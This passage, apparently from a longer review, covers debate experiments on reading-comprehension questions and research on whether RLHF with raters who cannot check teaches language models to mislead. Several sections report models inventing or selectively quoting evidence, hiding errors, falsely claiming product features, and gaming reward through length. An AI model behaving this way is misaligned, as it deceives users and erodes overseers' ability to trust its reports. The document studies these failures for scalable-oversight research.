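The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked freelance writers who knew a story to argue for each answer, using up to three quotations. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds with the story, the quotations and the arguments. The quotations improved their accuracy, but the arguments did not improve it further. Workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument or more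 quotations. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, many because they found them misleading.

That experiment had no counter-arguments, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added them, selected better judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges still did no better than with quotations alone.

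Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept the story from the judges entirely. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that software had confirmed were in the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. A judge's score was

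$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05t,$$

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. One more round cost about as much as lowering that probability from 80% to 77%, so judges had a reason to continue only if they expected to learn something. In a comparison condition, the judge talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

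In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. For each turn, the model wrote 16 drafts and the program picked the most persuasive one. A transcript had at most 900 words, about four minutes of reading, while the typical story had about 7,000 tokens.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | With debate | Without debate |
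|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3% with quotations, 68.0% without |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters | None | 88% | 78% with one adviser, 60% with no help |

(The first row covers questions whose wrong option had attracted both hurried and careful readers. In the second row, judges could decline to answer, and did so about 7% of the time.)

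Judges had reliable quotations in all four experiments, so the quotations alone don't explain why the later ones succeeded. But they mattered more when judges couldn't open the story, because without verification a debater could have invented a line and the judge couldn't have known. Both studies by Parrish and colleagues gave the comparison group the quotations too, so they measured only what arguments add for someone who can also search the text. Khan and colleagues' gain from 60% to 88% combines the effect of arguments with the effect of seeing any of the story.

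The lead over a single adviser is better evidence for debate, since the adviser could also quote from the story but had no opponent to quote the lines the adviser left out. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser who is wrong half of the time is a deliberately harsh comparison. Debate would probably have a smaller advantage over an assistant that is usually right and isn't trying to mislead.

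The skill of the debaters matters too. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the students, debate was no better than a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early.

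In one of their ten conditions, Jain and colleagues showed raters a debate, which consisted of two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The debate neither helped nor misled them. These raters could search the web, so the result fits the pattern that debate helps most when judges have no other way to reach the evidence. The debate also had twice as much text as any other kind of help, and raters may have skipped it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which did not involve long texts, reports that debate led to more accurate judgments of claims about COVID-19 than a single adviser did.

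For the housing report, debate could help the judge notice that something is missing from the text, which highlights can't do. If a model defending answer B couldn't quote a line about the director's warning, the judge would have some reason to think that no such line appears anywhere in the 7,500 words. But the QuALITY experiments always paired one right answer with one wrong one. Two real answers may share an error, and neither debater would gain by mentioning it.

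### When the judge is a model

A model that can read the whole source could also judge answers itself. On QuALITY's hard questions, Khan and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy for a model judge with access to the story, compared with 89% for people who had read it in Pang and colleagues' study. The model chose between two options while the people chose among four, but after the correction for guessing used earlier for timed readers, both scores are about 85%. The model had somewhat easier questions, since Khan and colleagues kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. Still, a model from 2023 or early 2024 was already close to a careful human reader on stories of this length, as VeriFact was to clinicians on patients' records.

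Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, used much longer documents, of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens in English and Chinese. They divided the work between people and models rather than comparing the two. Several models drafted questions and answers about each document, with the reasoning behind them, and people checked the drafts. Two annotators then verified every part of each answer before checking five models' answers for anything it had missed. An expert settled any doubts. In an audit of 300 of the 1,500 finished items, 97.3% had fully correct answers.

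That is far better than Bai and colleagues' reviewers did, though those reviewers had to find the answers themselves. An English document of 256,000 tokens would take 11 to 14 hours to read, so the annotators probably relied on the models' reasoning to find the relevant passages. This should work well for catching a wrong item in an answer, but if all the models had overlooked the same passage, the annotators would have had nothing to direct them to it.

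## What happens to a model trained on labels from raters who could not check?

Training a model on thousands of mistaken ratings can change how it answers everyone. The concern is that raters who can't check an answer reward what looks right, and the reward model learns to predict their choices, so it gives high scores to answers that look right. Training the language model to raise those scores then favors answers that only look right wherever they are easier to produce than correct ones.

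Experiments on length, tone and citations have measured the first step directly. Researchers have measured the second step for a few features, mainly length and confidence. Evidence for the third step comes mostly from small models, so applying it to the large models that developers release requires some inference.

A short calculation shows why the third step is plausible. The hurried rater in the first example accepted 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Because 80% of the answers were right, the rater approved 90% overall. If training raised the share of right answers to 90%, approval would rise to 92.5%. If training instead made wrong answers as convincing as right ones, approval would reach 95%. To reach 95% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right every time. If raters can't tell right from wrong at all, they accept both at the same rate, so greater accuracy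 doesn't raise approval.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general version of this argument. In their setup, a rater sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best under that belief. RLHF then maximizes apparent value, which on average is

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate}.$$

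If RLHF produces a system that looks better to raters than the best possible one but is actually worse, raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best one. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, as when a system hides error messages while installing software. They call the second overjustification, where a system gives up some real value to prove that it did well, for example by producing a long log that the user doesn't want.

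The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the highest-scoring behavior. It doesn't show how large the loss would be, and there is no loss if the behavior that looks best is also the best, so the loss has to be measured.

### Longer answers

The easiest effect to measure is the change in answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train small Llama models on three sets of preference labels, including human choices between WebGPT answers. They grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared reward scores before and after training within each band, so any gain within a band couldn't come from much longer answers.

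| Source of labels | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices between WebGPT answers | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on technical answers | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Machine-made labels for conversations | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length. On the WebGPT questions, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models imitating human preferences, and they may have favored longer answers. But that preference can't fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer answers to the WebGPT questions and won only 48% of the time.

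A small bias in raters' choices can become a much larger one in the reward model. Raters for WebGPT preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most comparisons, and that raters had usually preferred the longer answer in the ones it learned easily.

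Developers have since tried to remove length bias, with mixed results. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a model from the company MiniMax, describes AI judges that preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Corrections made before training often failed, so the company monitored answer length during training and adjusted the judges when answers started getting longer.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on math problems that had both short and wordy correct answers. An older model gave wordy answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes lower than a wrong answer's. On other questions, all five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty.

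Correcting one bias can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. The model wrote shorter answers but became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged, so RLHF doesn't always make a model overconfident.

### Raters before and after training

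In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF to test whether the training made errors harder to catch. The questions were about stories in QuALITY, and the researchers paired the right answer to each with the most tempting wrong one. A small Llama 2 model chose between the two and wrote an argument for its choice.

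The researchers first trained the model to imitate arguments from Michael and colleagues' debate experiment. They then applied RLHF with one of two reward models. They trained the task-specific one on people's judgments of arguments in Khan and colleagues' study, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena.

For the human test, the researchers hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a practice round they kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, so at normal reading speed a rater could read about a fifth of one in that time. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

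The results cover 250 questions for each reward model. The model's accuracy barely changed after RLHF, but raters' judgments did.

| Reward model | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| General | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |

Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Lower effort is also an unlikely explanation, because raters used the full three minutes for both versions. Raters did worse than chance when they judged the model trained with the task-specific reward model.

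Raters accepted more wrong answers but hardly any more right ones, so they hadn't simply become more generous. If the number of right answers stayed the same, the rise in approval equals the extra right answers accepted plus the extra wrong ones, and the rise in errors equals the extra wrong answers accepted minus the extra right ones. Solving these equations shows that, in every 100 judgments, raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones from the task-specific version, and about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one from the general version.

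Raters' written reasons suggest how RLHF changed the model's arguments. The model invented evidence even before RLHF, but raters often found it irrelevant or nonsensical, and in some arguments the model switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, it defended one answer throughout, used invented or selectively quoted evidence that seemed relevant, and made subtler errors about cause and effect. One rater agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because of the statistics in the argument. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how common each pattern was.

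Wen and colleagues also trained a version that earned reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the reward, not reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing. In a separate experiment, programmers had 10 minutes to check a program and could run it, but their false acceptance rate still rose, as in the main experiment, from 29.6% to 47.9%.

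### Two faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. They found that the reward models never received the story. The story is missing from the list of reward model inputs in an appendix to the original paper, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

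The language model received the story during RLHF, but the code cut it to roughly a tenth of its length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the remaining text, and it classified 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from that text. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would be right about 57% of the time, so training could hardly have raised accuracy. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

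The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the language model reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again omitted or shortened the stories, accuracy stayed near chance. Accuracy had therefore been low mainly because of the missing text rather than the older model.

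In that last run, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and the critics conclude that reward hacking, or gaming the reward, had disappeared. They define reward hacking narrowly. If a model's reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance, the gain must come from something else, possibly more persuasive arguments.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's wrong answers would fool more people. Even if the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, raters would accept fewer wrong answers overall because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They would accept about 20 in every 100 judgments after training, compared with 24 before. Chandna and colleagues also didn't rerun the task-specific version or the programming experiment, where the code cut off about a third of the problem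 descriptions.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design. They argued that real raters don't have time to check a long text for every answer, and that Khan and colleagues' judges didn't see the story either. They also said that shortening inputs is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The critics responded that Khan and colleagues' judges had other help, such as verified quotations.

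The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the language model. A reward model without the story is an extreme but reasonable stand-in for raters who never open the source. Withholding the story from the language model is harder to defend, because that left persuasion as almost the only way to earn more reward. A developer training a model to answer questions about a housing report would normally give it the report.

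The critics accept that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training, and their results justify the doubt. The figures of 65.1% and 70.2% come from one small model that usually couldn't find the answer.

A judge without the source can reward only plausibility, so two equally plausible answers get the same score even if the source contradicts one of them. The judge can still reject an argument that contradicts itself or common knowledge, but answer B's invented warning from the director does neither.

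Giving the reward model the source may not be enough either, if the raters who labeled its training data skipped the source. The critics' corrected run doesn't test this, because it used a general reward model, not one trained on hurried judgments of the stories.

### When the model has the facts

A better test would give the model the facts and withhold them only from the rater. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations without learning whether the assistant had told the truth.

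In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then examined what the trained assistants said about a feature the customer wanted, such as an 8K screen. The table shows how often one of the assistants, a Llama 3 model, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
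| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the assistant was about seven times as likely to claim a feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so customers could learn very little from the claim. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the assistant treated as true. Those estimates changed much less than its claims, which suggests that it still had the right information but had stopped reporting it reliably.

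This avoids the problem of the shortened stories, because an honest answer was always available. But the simulated customer could not check claims at all, while a rater with a long document can at least search it. The effect was also much weaker outside the shopping task. Four kinds of misleading language, including true statements chosen to give a false impression, rose by 27 to 58% in the shopping conversations but by only 8 to 10% across a broader set of assistant roles.

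In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues also tried asking the simulated customer for a preference only after telling it whether the purchased product met the requirement. They compared the two training methods in a study with 200 people, who rated the assistant from 1 to 5 right after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Assistant trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
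|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after learning the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. A shopper learns the facts when they open the box, but a rater judging an answer about a housing report or a patient's record may never learn that it was wrong unless someone reads the source.
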